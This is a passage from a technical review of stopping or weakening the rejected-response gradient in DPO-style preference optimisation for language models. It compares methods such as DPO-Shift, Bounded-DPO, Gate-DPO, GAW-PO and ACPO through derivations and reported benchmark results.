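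The symmetric design also provides two guarantees that one-sided updates do not. A small step on a single pair never shrinks that pair's margin, as shown earlier. On a whole dataset, a small enough step along the full gradient lowers the average loss, although some pairs' margins may shrink.

The rejected gradient adds ‖l‖² − w·l to the change in the gap. This amount is positive unless the two gradients overlap strongly and the rejected one is shorter. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) prove a related lemma in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They compare an update containing both terms with one that drops the rejected term and so has the same form as the rejected-detached update. For any model, there is a dataset on which the update with both terms widens the gap at least as much as the other. If w·l is also zero or negative on average, the rejected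 term makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely than they would be without it.

That last condition limits the lemma's scope. Displacement in a single step requires a positive w·l, so the lemma's stronger conclusion applies only where there would be no reason to detach the rejected response.

The maximum-likelihood argument has limits of its own, because raters may not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the optimum without that assumption. If the dataset pairs chosen responses from a distribution q_w with independent rejected responses from a distribution q_l, the optimal policy is proportional to

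π_ref(y | x) · [q_w(y | x) / q_l(y | x)]^(1/β).

DPO then in effect treats log(q_w/q_l) as the reward, which may differ from the reward the raters used. But the rejected responses still determine the denominator, q_l, of that target.

We can also infer little from the fit about responses that no rater compared. In the three-token example, the uncompared token gained probability under symmetric DPO. Pan and colleagues state a theorem that DPO leaves the probability of such a response unchanged, but their proof treats every log-ratio as a free variable and does not require probabilities to sum to one.

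### What imitation leaves out

Consider two summaries of an article that are identical except that the rejected one gives a wrong date. Their shared text gives their gradients a large common part c, so the chosen gradient is w = c + u and the rejected gradient is l = c + v. The symmetric step is w − l = u − v, so the common part cancels and training acts only on the difference between the summaries. The rejected-detached step is w = c + u, which mostly teaches the model to write summaries like these two, including the one with the wrong date.

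The shared weight still depends on the rejected response, but it is a single number per pair and carries no information about which words were wrong.

Tajwar and colleagues observed the expected pattern in trained models. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses raised the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses, and the gap between them stayed close to zero on held-out data, while DPO produced a wider gap. Their fine-tuning baseline leaves out the rejected response instead of detaching it, but for any single pair, its update points in the same direction as the update from DPO with the rejected response detached.

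### The early experiments

Tajwar and colleagues studied when lowering the likelihood of dispreferred responses helps, starting with a toy problem. Each response was a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the reward function was known exactly. In one version, the reference model rarely produced the best responses, and in the other, the best responses were close to its most likely outputs. One baseline was best-of-N, which fine-tunes on the highest-reward response out of several. The researchers then added a term that lowered the likelihood of the dispreferred response.

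This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the downward push, because the upward half of the loss stays the same. The extra term substantially improved best-of-N in both versions and brought it close to IPO. When the reference model already favoured good responses, IPO had a smaller advantage over the best supervised method, and in a simpler problem with one-token responses, plain best-of-N beat IPO.

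Language models trained on artificial length preferences behaved similarly. DPO clearly beat fine-tuning on the chosen responses when shorter responses were better, and also when the researchers skewed the preference data towards lengths that the reference model seldom produced. The methods performed about equally when the best length was the dataset's average. On two real preference datasets, AlpacaFarm (with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model) and UltraFeedback (with Mistral 7B), DPO improved the score from a separate reward model more than fine-tuning did.

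With Mistral on UltraFeedback, DPO raised the log-probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one, but with Pythia on AlpacaFarm it lowered both. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback's pairs are easier to separate because the two responses in a pair often come from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

A year earlier, Rafailov and colleagues had found that fine-tuning a model to imitate the chosen summaries of Reddit posts did not significantly improve on the starting model. In the same task, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written reference about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method.

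They also tested the unlikelihood baseline that had produced meaningless summaries on a simpler task, writing positive film reviews with GPT-2-large. They varied the strength of the downward term between 0.05 and 1, but DPO still achieved the highest reward at every distance from the reference model. The baseline's failures are not evidence against the rejected-detached design, because that design retains the shared weight and the baseline lacks it.

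None of these models had more than 7 billion parameters, and all of them are now old. A more lasting problem is that fine-tuning on chosen responses lacks not only DPO's rejected gradient but also its shared weight and reference model. The experiments therefore show that DPO as a whole beats fine-tuning on chosen responses, at least when the reference model starts far from good responses, but not how much of the gain comes from the rejected gradient.

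### Negative supervision without a downward push

In *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute DPO's advantage over further fine-tuning to the rejected responses. They worked with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, and used 10,000 examples from each of three datasets. Their closest comparison is between fine-tuning on the dataset's annotations alone and DPO with those annotations as chosen responses and the model's own answers as rejected ones.

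Across eight benchmarks, DPO gained a net total of 2.3, 7.9 and 4.8 points on the three datasets, while fine-tuning gained 1.1, 1.0 and 3.7. DPO gained more on all three, but its lead was large only on the second. On a ninth benchmark, MME, which the paper's totals leave out, fine-tuning did better on two of the three datasets.

Zhu and colleagues support their explanation by deriving that the DPO gradient is a scaled difference of two fine-tuning gradients. The gradient does have this form, but they print the wrong scaling factor. The correct factor is βσ(−m), whereas theirs is one over the difference of the log-ratios, which would be infinite at the start of training.

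Their most informative experiment does not train the model to lower the probability of rejected answers. They compare each rejected answer with the annotation, find the errors, and write new question-and-answer pairs that correct them. If the model mistook a travel book for a recipe book, for example, they add the question "Is this a recipe book?" with the answer "No." Ordinary fine-tuning on the annotations and these corrections gained 14.4, 16.2 and 18.7 points, more than any of the three DPO variants they tested. GPT-4 wrote the corrections for two of the three datasets and may have added its own knowledge, but they built the corrections for the third, a set of book covers, without a language model.

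So the rejected responses contained information that the model didn't learn by imitating the chosen ones, as the symmetric position holds. But the model could learn this information from positive examples, so the experiment leaves open whether a negative gradient is the best way to teach it.

The downward push accounts for only part of DPO's lead over plain fine-tuning, because the reference model also contributes. When Zhu and colleagues added a KL penalty to plain fine-tuning, it closed about 40% to 80% of the gap to DPO on three benchmarks. On one of them, the multimodal test MMB, fine-tuning scored 63.6 without the penalty and 64.2 with it, compared with 65.0 for DPO.

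### Does the rejected response matter much?

Pan and colleagues varied the chosen and rejected responses separately. They gave each prompt five responses, ranked from best to worst by a reward model, and ran DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model after supervised fine-tuning. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, a length-corrected win rate against a baseline model. The model scored 12.7 before DPO.

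When the rejected response was always the worst one, using better chosen responses from UltraFeedback raised the score from 25.8 to 26.7, 30.9 and 36.5. When the chosen response was always the best one, using better rejected responses lowered the score from 36.5 to 34.5, 34.2 and 33.6. The score varied by 10.7 points in the first case and 2.9 in the second, even though the average reward varied more for the rejected responses (by 5.3) than for the chosen ones (by 4.0).

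A second experiment widened the reward gap by swapping only the rejected responses, which added 0.8 or 1.4 points. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap nearly constant added 7.1 or 8.7 points. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses matters most, and on this measure their data support that conclusion.

They also report no monotonic trend in results as the quality of the rejected responses changes. That is true of their smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, but less so of UltraFeedback, where scores on three of the five benchmarks fell at every step as the rejected responses improved, though the effect was small.

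The experiment varied which response the gradient pushed down, but every run kept the rejected gradient on. These results therefore do not justify detaching the rejected response.

The two questions can have very different answers. In the decomposition w = c + u and l = c + v, suppose that ‖c‖² = 9, and that u and v have length 1 and are orthogonal to c and to each other. Suppose also that another possible rejected response has gradient c + v′, where v′ has length 1 and is orthogonal to c, u and v. In units of C, the chosen log-probability rises by 1 in the symmetric design with either rejected response. If the rejected response is detached, the chosen log-probability rises by 10, and the rejected log-probability rises by 9 instead of falling by 1. Here the choice of rejected response makes no difference to the chosen log-probability, but the presence of the rejected gradient makes a large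 difference, because any rejected response whose gradient contains c will cancel that common part.

### When the rejected response comes from the current policy

Pan and colleagues' theorem on online training is a more direct challenge to the symmetric position. In their setting, the chosen responses are fixed and the current policy generates a fresh rejected response at every step. They show that for small β the DPO gradient is then approximately

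(β/2) ∇ { −E[log π_θ(y_w | x)] + (β/2) KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) }.

The first term in the braces is the loss for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The second is a weak penalty on drift from the reference model, with a coefficient of 0.05 at β = 0.1.

The reason is a standard identity. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the gradient of the log-probability is zero:

Σ_y π_θ(y | x) ∇log π_θ(y | x) = ∇ Σ_y π_θ(y | x) = ∇1 = 0.

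If every pair had the same weight, the downward pushes on rejected responses would cancel on average. But the shared weight is larger when the rejected response has a higher log-ratio, so the pushes leave a remainder, which is the gradient of the KL penalty. The rejected gradient therefore has a modest function in this setting.

The two-answer example also shows, without the approximation, that whether the rejected gradient changes where training settles depends on the source of the rejected responses. Suppose the chosen response is A in 70% of pairs and the policy samples the rejected one. A pair with A chosen and B rejected then has probability 0.7 · π(B), and the reverse pair has probability 0.3 · π(A). The balance condition is the same as for the rejected-detached design, so symmetric DPO now also settles at a ratio of 2.2. If the rejected responses instead come from a fixed reference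 model that gives both answers equal probability, the ratio is 4,800 again.

The theorem does not apply to most preference datasets, which are fixed in advance. Its derivation also replaces σ(−m) with 1/2 − m/4, which becomes negative once the margin m exceeds 2. The cancellation also requires the rejected response to be an ordinary sample from the policy. Tajwar and colleagues instead drew several responses from the current policy, ranked them with a reward model and paired better ones with worse ones. Both responses in such a pair are selected by rank, so neither gradient averages to zero. In their length tasks, when the best responses were far from the reference model's usual output, this version of DPO beat on-policy supervised methods, which have no term that lowers the probability of rejected responses.

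### Training on the chosen responses alone

Pan and colleagues tested their theorem by comparing online DPO with fine-tuning on the best responses. The scores were close, with online DPO slightly ahead on nine of ten comparisons across the two datasets. They do not set the same fine-tuning run against ordinary DPO, but their results allow it, because the chosen responses are the same. On UltraFeedback the scores were:

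| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU (knowledge) | IFEval (instructions) | TruthfulQA | GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuning on best responses | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, rejected from current policy | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, best against second-best | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| DPO, best against worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

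Rejected responses added almost nothing on AlpacaEval 2, where fine-tuning alone achieved 97% of the gain of best-against-worst DPO and beat DPO when the rejected response was the second-best. They helped more on most of the other benchmarks. Fine-tuning slightly lowered the MMLU and IFEval scores, while best-against-worst DPO raised them by about 3 points each, and its gain on TruthfulQA was 1.5 times that of fine-tuning. On Open Assistant 2, DPO led fine-tuning by between 0.8 and 2.4 points on four benchmarks and trailed by 0.3 on GSM8K.

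This is better evidence for the symmetric design than the early experiments, because the model is newer and the chosen responses are matched. But the conditions still differ, since fine-tuning used twice the peak learning rate and had neither a reference model nor a shared weight. The missing reference model could by itself explain some of the lost MMLU and IFEval points, because a KL penalty helped so much in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. A clean test would repeat the best-against-worst run with a single `detach()` added to the rejected log-probability, keeping the same pairs, reference model and learning rate.

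## The case for stopping or weakening the rejected gradient

Researchers who want a weaker rejected gradient mostly accept that rejected responses carry useful information, but they object to how DPO uses it. Lowering a rejected response's probability reduces the DPO loss however unlikely that response already is, and it can also lower the probability of other outputs. Designers can stop the rejected gradient completely or weaken it, but nearly all the published evidence is about weakening it.

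### What has no limit and what does

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) consider a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. If training cuts the chosen probability to 0.04, the DPO loss still falls if the rejected probability drops below 0.01. As the rejected probability approaches zero, the loss approaches its minimum for any chosen probability above zero.

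They also note that the derivative of the loss with respect to π_θ(y_l) contains the factor 1/π_θ(y_l), which grows without bound as the rejected response becomes improbable, and they conclude that DPO's updates are unbounded. *InfoPO* (2025) makes a similar argument about the norm of the gradient. But training updates the parameters rather than the probabilities directly. In a softmax, the derivative of a token's probability with respect to the logits is proportional to that probability, so the two factors cancel, and the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to the logits has norm at most √2. The shared weight also shrinks. At β = 0.1, with the chosen log-ratio at zero and the rejected one at −50, it is about 75 times smaller than at the start of training.

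Nothing in the loss stops the rejected log-probability from falling. The downward push weakens as it falls, but a smaller β delays this weakening. If the chosen log-probability and the norm of the rejected gradient stay constant, each tenfold increase in the number of steps eventually lowers the rejected log-probability by a further 2.3/β, which is 23 at the default β of 0.1 and about 1,150 at β = 0.002.

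The evidence of damage to other outputs comes from log-probability measurements. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports a DPO run with Pythia-410M, a small language model, on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences about dialogue. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.90 and that of the rejected responses by 26.35, while that of the model's most likely outputs rose by 5.85, which fits the squeezing effect. Texts unrelated to either response fell by 27.55 on average. This average is hard to interpret because the unrelated texts include both sensible answers to other prompts and shuffled words, and lowering the probability of shuffled words does not make the model worse.

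Cho and colleagues found that the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses fell under DPO, and inferred that the probability moved to outputs outside the training data. But responses of ordinary length have tiny probabilities, so a fall in their sum frees almost no probability for other outputs. The inference holds only if the probabilities of many similar responses also fall, as Cho and colleagues suppose.

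### Full detachment as weighted fine-tuning

With the rejected response detached, DPO takes the same steps as this loss:

L″ = −sg(βσ(−m)) · log π_θ(y_w | x)

This is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, with each pair weighted less as its margin grows. No term directly lowers the probability of any response, which removes the source of the complaints above. The shrinking weight also makes the policy less likely than under ordinary fine-tuning to keep drifting once it has learned a preference.

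The weight fades less if the rejected response rises along with the chosen one. If the chosen log-ratio reaches +30 at β = 0.1 and the rejected one stays at zero, the weight σ(−m) drops from 0.5 to 0.047. If the rejected one has risen to +25, the weight drops only to 0.38. Tajwar and colleagues saw the two rise almost together under ordinary fine-tuning. If the same happens here, the weight changes little, and the design amounts to fine-tuning at a lower learning rate.

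A limited literature search found no experiment that detaches the whole rejected log-probability in a DPO-style loss, though one may exist. The closest published methods keep part of the rejected gradient. Most of them also change the margin, which a stop-gradient leaves unchanged, so their results may not hold for full detachment.

### One factor for every pair

The plainest way to weaken the rejected gradient is to treat every pair alike. *3D-Properties*, a paper at the 2025 ICLR conference, gives the two gradients different weights. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected log-ratio by a factor f between 0 and 1. With r_w and r_l for the chosen and rejected log-ratios, their loss is

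L = −log σ(β[r_w − f · r_l]).

Attenuation multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a factor f below 1, and this matters even when f is close to 1. The DPO loss stays the same if both log-ratios fall by the same amount. With attenuation, if both fall by s, the quantity inside σ falls by β(1 − f)s, so the loss goes up. If f is above 1, the loss instead goes down when both fall by the same amount. Yang and colleagues tried f = 1.05 on Llama 3 8B, and the model soon produced unreadable text.

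Yang and colleagues also derive how the effect of one step differs from that of a DPO step. In the notation of the first-order table, the chosen log-probability ends up higher by (1 − f) w·l, and the gap between the two log-probabilities changes by an extra (1 − f)(w·l − ‖l‖²). Both formulas assume that the two losses have the same shared weight, which is true at the start of training but not later. They estimated the signs for a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the test set of UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-rated responses. The inner product w·l was positive for 71.4% of pairs, so weakening the rejected gradient helps the chosen response on those pairs and hurts it on the others. The second expression was negative for 81.7% of pairs, so the gap grows more slowly on those pairs. They call this a fundamental trade-off and recommend values of f near 1.

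They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B on UltraFeedback with ten fixed values of f and scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. A selection:

| Factor f | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

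Three of the ten fixed factors beat DPO on Llama, and none did on Qwen, where 0.95 tied. Some schedules that varied f during training did better on Qwen, the best scoring 7.04. The differences near f = 1 look like noise, since moving from 0.9 to 0.95 lowers Llama's score by 0.3 points and raises Qwen's by 0.15. The decline at low f is more consistent. At f = 0.5, Llama kept 55% of DPO's gain over the starting model and Qwen kept 27%. These results are evidence against heavy attenuation at ordinary values of β, and they offer little support for full detachment.

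The effect on likelihoods is much larger than the effect on scores. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. On held-out chosen responses, it was 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 with f = 0.95, a rise of about 1.4 in the average log-probability per token. Yang and colleagues also report that a judge model preferred the outputs of DPO-Shift to those of DPO when f was close to 1. The judge saw the dataset's reference answer and had to consider how close each output was to it, which favours any method that raises the likelihood of such answers.

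### Replacing the rejected probability with a mixture

Cho and colleagues' own proposal, Bounded-DPO, puts a floor under the rejected term. In the loss, they replace the policy's probability of the rejected response with a mixture that gives a share μ to the policy and 1 − μ to the reference model. The loss becomes

L = −log σ(β[r_w − log(μe^(r_l) + 1 − μ)]).

The logarithm cannot drop below log(1 − μ), however far the probability of the rejected response falls. At the preferred setting of μ = 0.5, this bound is −0.69, so with β = 0.1 the rejected response can add at most 0.07 to the margin. Any further reduction in the loss has to come from the chosen response.

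In Bounded-DPO, the rejected gradient is scaled relative to the chosen gradient by the factor μe^(r_l)/(μe^(r_l) + 1 − μ), which is σ(r_l) at μ = 0.5. In that case, the factor starts at one half, drops to 0.047 when the rejected log-ratio reaches −3, and is about two billionths at −20. A log-ratio of −3 is a small change for a response of a few hundred tokens, so Bounded-DPO becomes nearly the same as training on the chosen response alone. Unlike full detachment, though, it resumes pushing the rejected response down if that response becomes more likely again.

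The floor also protects the chosen response. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, and the bracket in the loss is zero. If the loss on the pair never rises after that, the bracket never becomes negative, so

π_θ(y_w | x) ≥ π_ref(y_w | x) · (μe^(r_l) + 1 − μ) ≥ (1 − μ) π_ref(y_w | x).

At μ = 0.5, the chosen response can lose at most half its initial probability, a drop of 0.69 in log-probability. This bound is guaranteed for a dataset with a single pair. In ordinary training, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, and the bound may not hold for those pairs.

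At μ = 1 the loss is DPO. At μ = 0 it becomes −log σ(βr_w), which deletes the rejected term instead of detaching it. Cho and colleagues consider both extremes generally undesirable.

In a diagnostic run, Qwen 0.5B was trained for 100 epochs on one per cent of UltraFeedback. DPO lowered the likelihoods of both the chosen and rejected responses, whereas Bounded-DPO modestly raised the chosen likelihood and modestly lowered the rejected one. On IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a total score of 25.25 after DPO and 27.15 after Bounded-DPO, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.73 and 74.28 respectively. On GSM8K, the small model scored 27.45 after DPO and 29.95 after Bounded-DPO. Each configuration was run only once, and on prompt-level loose accuracy, one of IFEval's measures, Bounded-DPO's lead with the small model was 11 of 541 prompts.

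The comparison also included DPO with an added supervised loss on the chosen response. The added loss does not change the rejected gradient, but it strengthens the chosen one so much that their proportions change more than under most attenuation schemes. With the common setting of β = 0.1 and a coefficient of 1 on the supervised loss, the chosen gradient starts with weight 1.05 and the rejected one with 0.05. In the diagnostic run, this combined loss pushed the probability of the chosen responses towards 1 and moved the policy far from the reference model. The combined loss still beat plain DPO on IFEval with both models, but not on GSM8K.

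### A gate on improbable responses

A fixed factor weakens the push on every rejected response, including those that the model still finds likely and that most need correcting. *Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens it only where the rejected response has already become improbable. The method, Gate-DPO, uses the loss

L = −log σ(β[r_w − g · r_l]), with g = sg(σ(α(s − τ))).

The statistic s summarizes the rejected response's token probabilities. The sequence version uses their geometric mean, and the token version uses their 10% quantile, which can reveal a few very unlikely tokens that the mean would hide. Both versions use a single gate for each response. The gate is half open when s equals the threshold τ, and α, set to 50, controls how sharply it closes.

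Gate-DPO weakens the rejected term but never removes it entirely, although the sequence version comes close for the least likely responses. With that version's default τ of 0.10, a response with a geometric mean of 0.2 keeps 99% of its rejected term and one with 0.05 keeps 8%. Because s cannot be negative, the gate cannot fall below σ(−ατ), which is 0.7% for the sequence version. The token version has a default τ of 0.005 and a minimum of 43.8%, so it never removes much more than half of the rejected term. During training, the average gate value stayed between about 58% and 69% for both versions.

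The gate sits inside the margin, and this gives it a second effect. When the rejected log-ratio is negative, the gate raises the shared weight, which a pure stop-gradient, full or partial, leaves at its DPO value for the same policy. The table compares the options for a pair with log-ratios of +10 and −20, with both pushes divided by β:

| Loss | Value inside σ | Push on chosen | Push on rejected |
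|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3.0 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Rejected-detached | 3.0 | 0.047 | 0 |
| Partial stop-gradient, one tenth live | 3.0 | 0.047 | 0.005 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.069 | 0.055 |
| Gate-DPO, g = 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| Bounded-DPO, μ = 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.26 | nearly 0 |

The gate of 0.1 only halves the push on the rejected response, because the higher shared weight offsets most of the reduction. Its main effect is to push the chosen response five times as hard. DPO-Shift with a factor of 0.8 pushes this rejected response down harder than DPO does. In losses of this kind, "weakening" the rejected gradient means weakening it relative to the chosen gradient.

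*Gradient-Gated DPO* confirms the second effect by tracking the average shared weight on held-out pairs. With Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH, this weight fell by 43.5% over the measured part of training under DPO and by about 25% with either gate. The gates slowed the decline in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. No run applied the same gate as a partial stop-gradient, so the experiments do not show how much of the gain comes from weakening the rejected gradient and how much from strengthening the chosen one.

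The main results below are for Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH. All figures are changes in log-probability from the model before preference training, and the gap is the margin divided by β.

| Method | Gap | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.40 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
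| Gate-DPO, sequence | +8.48 | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, token | +8.90 | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |

Gating reversed the fall of the chosen responses and greatly reduced the losses elsewhere, but the rejected responses still fell by more than 7. DPO-Shift hardly differed from DPO here, whereas Yang and colleagues measured large likelihood gains with it on bigger models.

The chosen log-probability rose under gating in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. In some of them, there was much less of a decline to correct. With LLaMA-7B, standard DPO lowered the chosen log-probability by only 0.06 on Anthropic-HH and raised it by 1.13 on UltraFeedback. With the same model on Anthropic-HH, the rejected log-probability rose by 0.08 under the token gate but fell by 0.88 under DPO. This rise is consistent with the first-order formulas, in which the rejected log-probability rises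 whenever the gate is below w·l/‖l‖².

When Pythia-410M was given "extended" fine-tuning, an extra round of supervised training before DPO, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 12.20. Adding a sequence gate with a lower threshold of 0.03 still left a fall of 5.42, because the gate seldom closed. In a separate sweep, higher thresholds kept raising the chosen log-probability up to the largest value tried, 0.20. This is expected, since more attenuation moves the method closer to imitating the chosen responses. A designer therefore cannot set the threshold using chosen likelihood alone.

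The sweep shows the same direction of effect but leaves its size uncertain. For what should be the same model, data and training budget, it gives the DPO baseline a chosen change of −4.84 instead of −11.90, and the sequence gate +3.50 instead of +1.17. The paper does not explain the difference.

The evidence that users would notice a difference is weak. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared answers from gated and ungated models on 30 prompts, choosing the one closer in meaning to a reference. The gated model won all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%, but the comparisons share prompts and models, so they are not independent confirmations. Each rate combines two runs of 30 yes-or-no verdicts and should therefore be a multiple of 1/60, but neither 52.0% nor 68.7% is. Many answers from both kinds of model were also degenerate, with single words repeated dozens of times. *Gradient-Gated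 DPO* presents the evaluation as a pilot study.

### Sparing individual tokens

A rejected response is rarely wrong in every word, so *GAW-PO* gives each of its tokens a separate detached weight, while keeping the full term for the chosen response. Before training, the method computes the inner product of each rejected token's gradient with the gradient of the paired chosen response and with the average chosen gradient of the whole dataset, then takes the larger value. A high value means that penalizing the token would also make preferred behaviour less likely, so the token gets a low weight.

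The method turns these scores into weights by dividing them by the largest absolute score in the response and applying σ to the negative of the result. All weights therefore lie between σ(−1) ≈ 0.27 and σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so every token's penalty is reduced but not removed. In one example, a model had to classify oxides as acidic or basic, and the token "acid" received a low weight where it was correct and a high weight where it was wrong.

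The motivation for GAW-PO overstates DPO's effect on shared text. When the chosen and rejected responses open with the same passage, DPO's upward push on the chosen copy cancels its downward push on the rejected copy. GAW-PO gives the rejected copy lower weights, which leaves a net upward push, so it reinforces a passage that DPO was not penalizing. The argument is stronger after the responses diverge, because the same words then occur in different contexts and the pushes only partly cancel.

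The experiments used the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model after supervised fine-tuning, about 209,000 preference pairs, and 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering. At β = 0.1, GAW-PO averaged 41.99 and DPO 41.02, but DPO's learning rate was five times lower. A sweep over β used the same learning rate for both methods, and they behaved similarly at the larger values. DPO did best around β = 0.02 and had lost almost all its performance at β = 0.002, where GAW-PO reached its highest average, 47.82. This pattern fits the earlier calculation of the total fall. At β = 0.002, the shared weight barely shrinks until the log-ratios differ by hundreds, so only the reduced penalty limits the downward push on the rejected response.

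Two control runs at β = 0.002 measured how much the selection of tokens contributes. Giving every rejected token the same weight of 0.489, the average of the computed weights, resulted in a score of 45.73, and random weights resulted in 44.46. Roughly halving the weight of every rejected token therefore accounts for most of the recovery from DPO's collapse, and selecting tokens adds 2.09 points. More than half of that gain comes from one coding benchmark, HumanEval+, where the score was 75.35 with computed weights and 62.40 with uniform ones. Token selection made little difference on the mathematics benchmarks.

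The uniform control is DPO-Shift with a factor of about one half, the setting that did poorly on MT-Bench. The results may well differ because of β, although the models and benchmarks also differ. A strong downward push does a great deal of harm unless the shared weight fades quickly, in which case it does little.

### Easing off once a target is met

*ACPO* shrinks the coefficient on the rejected term once the margin passes a target. The target is 0.1 times the combined token count of the two responses, so longer pairs need a larger margin. In the experiments, the coefficient stayed between 0.3 and 0.95, so the method never fully stopped the rejected gradient and never reduced to ordinary DPO.

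The experiments trained two sizes of InternVL3, a model that answers questions about images, on 320,000 proprietary preference pairs. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the average chosen and rejected rewards ended near +10 and −20 under ACPO, and near +2 and −25 under DPO. The DPO run is a mild case of the problem. Its chosen reward fell from an earlier peak but finished above zero, so the chosen responses were still more likely than before training.

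At ACPO's final averages, a pair meets its target only if the two responses together have fewer than about 300 tokens. For longer pairs the coefficient remains at its cap of 0.95, and the method works like DPO-Shift with a fixed factor. On POPE, a test of whether a model claims to see objects that are absent, the comparison between the two depends on model size:

| Method | POPE, 14B model | POPE, 8B model |
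|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 88.48 | 88.80 |
| DPO | 86.89 | 86.85 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 89.00 | 86.87 |
| ACPO | 89.22 | 89.32 |

On the larger model, a constant five per cent reduction gave nearly the whole benefit. On the smaller one, only the varying coefficient helped. Both models improved by less than one point over their starting scores, so on this test ACPO mostly avoided damage that DPO caused. The gain was larger on MM-IFEval, a test of instruction following with images. The 14B model scored 0.480 before training, 0.500 after DPO and 0.570 after ACPO.

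### The smaller margin

Defenders of the symmetric design can answer that preference training is meant to widen the margin between chosen and rejected responses, and that weakening the rejected gradient makes it widen less. On Pythia-410M, Gate-DPO reduced the increase in the margin from 14.45 to between 8.48 and 8.90, a loss of about 40%. The loss is not inevitable, since ACPO finished with a slightly larger margin than DPO (about 30 against 27), but the first-order analysis by Yang and colleagues predicts a loss for most pairs.

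*Gradient-Gated DPO* replies that a smaller margin need not mean weaker preference learning. DPO's larger margin came from a steep fall in the likelihood of rejected responses, which also made chosen and unrelated responses less likely. The gated model preserved the likelihood of chosen and unrelated responses while still making rejected ones less likely. This describes the numbers fairly, but it does not establish that the gated model ranks new pairs as well as DPO does. Yang and colleagues measured ranking separately for DPO-Shift and found that the share of held-out pairs ranked correctly rose with f and was almost the same as DPO's when f was 0.9 or 0.95.

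By the maximum-likelihood argument, the gap should match how often raters prefer the chosen response, rather than be as large as possible. At β = 0.1, DPO's gap of 14.45 implies that they prefer it 81% of the time, and Gate-DPO's gap of 8.48 implies 70%. Either rate could be correct. If the true rate is 70%, DPO's gap is too large. But Gate-DPO has no mechanism for finding the true rate, and its smaller gap depends on the threshold and the length of training.

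The same results offer stronger evidence for keeping the gradients symmetric. IPO, which leaves both gradients in place and gives the gap a finite target, ended with the same gap as the sequence gate, 8.48, and its chosen responses fell by only 0.95. Cal-DPO, which keeps the full DPO gradient on both responses and adds penalties that pull the chosen log-ratio towards +5 and the rejected one towards −5, raised the chosen responses by 1.03, almost as much as gating did. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from limiting how far the log-ratios can move, which does not require a weaker rejected gradient. Gating still improved both methods. It turned IPO's fall of 0.95 into a rise of about 1 and reduced the loss on unrelated texts from 7.82 to between 1.46 and 2.76, while the gap shrank by a further 0.6 to 1.1.

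## The case for stopping the gradient on the chosen side

The chosen-detached design stops the gradient through the chosen log-probability itself. A much milder change stops it only through some other quantity computed along the chosen response. Token-level Direct Preference Optimization (TDPO), which makes the milder change, is the clearest published use of a stop-gradient on one side of a preference pair, but the reasons for that change do not apply to the chosen-detached design.

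### The drift term in TDPO

Zeng and colleagues began with an observation about DPO on film reviews from IMDb. As training went on, the policy drifted away from the reference model faster along rejected responses than along chosen ones. They measure this drift with the sequential KL divergence:

D(y) = Σ_t KL( π_ref(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_θ(· | x, y_<t) )

At each position, D compares the two models' distributions over every possible next token, whereas the log-ratio uses only their probabilities for the token that occurs.

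D enters the loss through a derivation, not as an added penalty. Zeng and colleagues treat each token as an action and score it by its advantage, meaning how much better it is than the average token the reference model would produce at that position. The advantage is β times the token's log-ratio minus the average log-ratio over the reference model's tokens. That average equals minus the KL divergence, so a whole response scores β(r + D), where r is its log-ratio. Putting these scores into the Bradley–Terry model gives the first version of the method, TDPO1:

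L₁ = −log σ( m + βD(y_w) − βD(y_l) )

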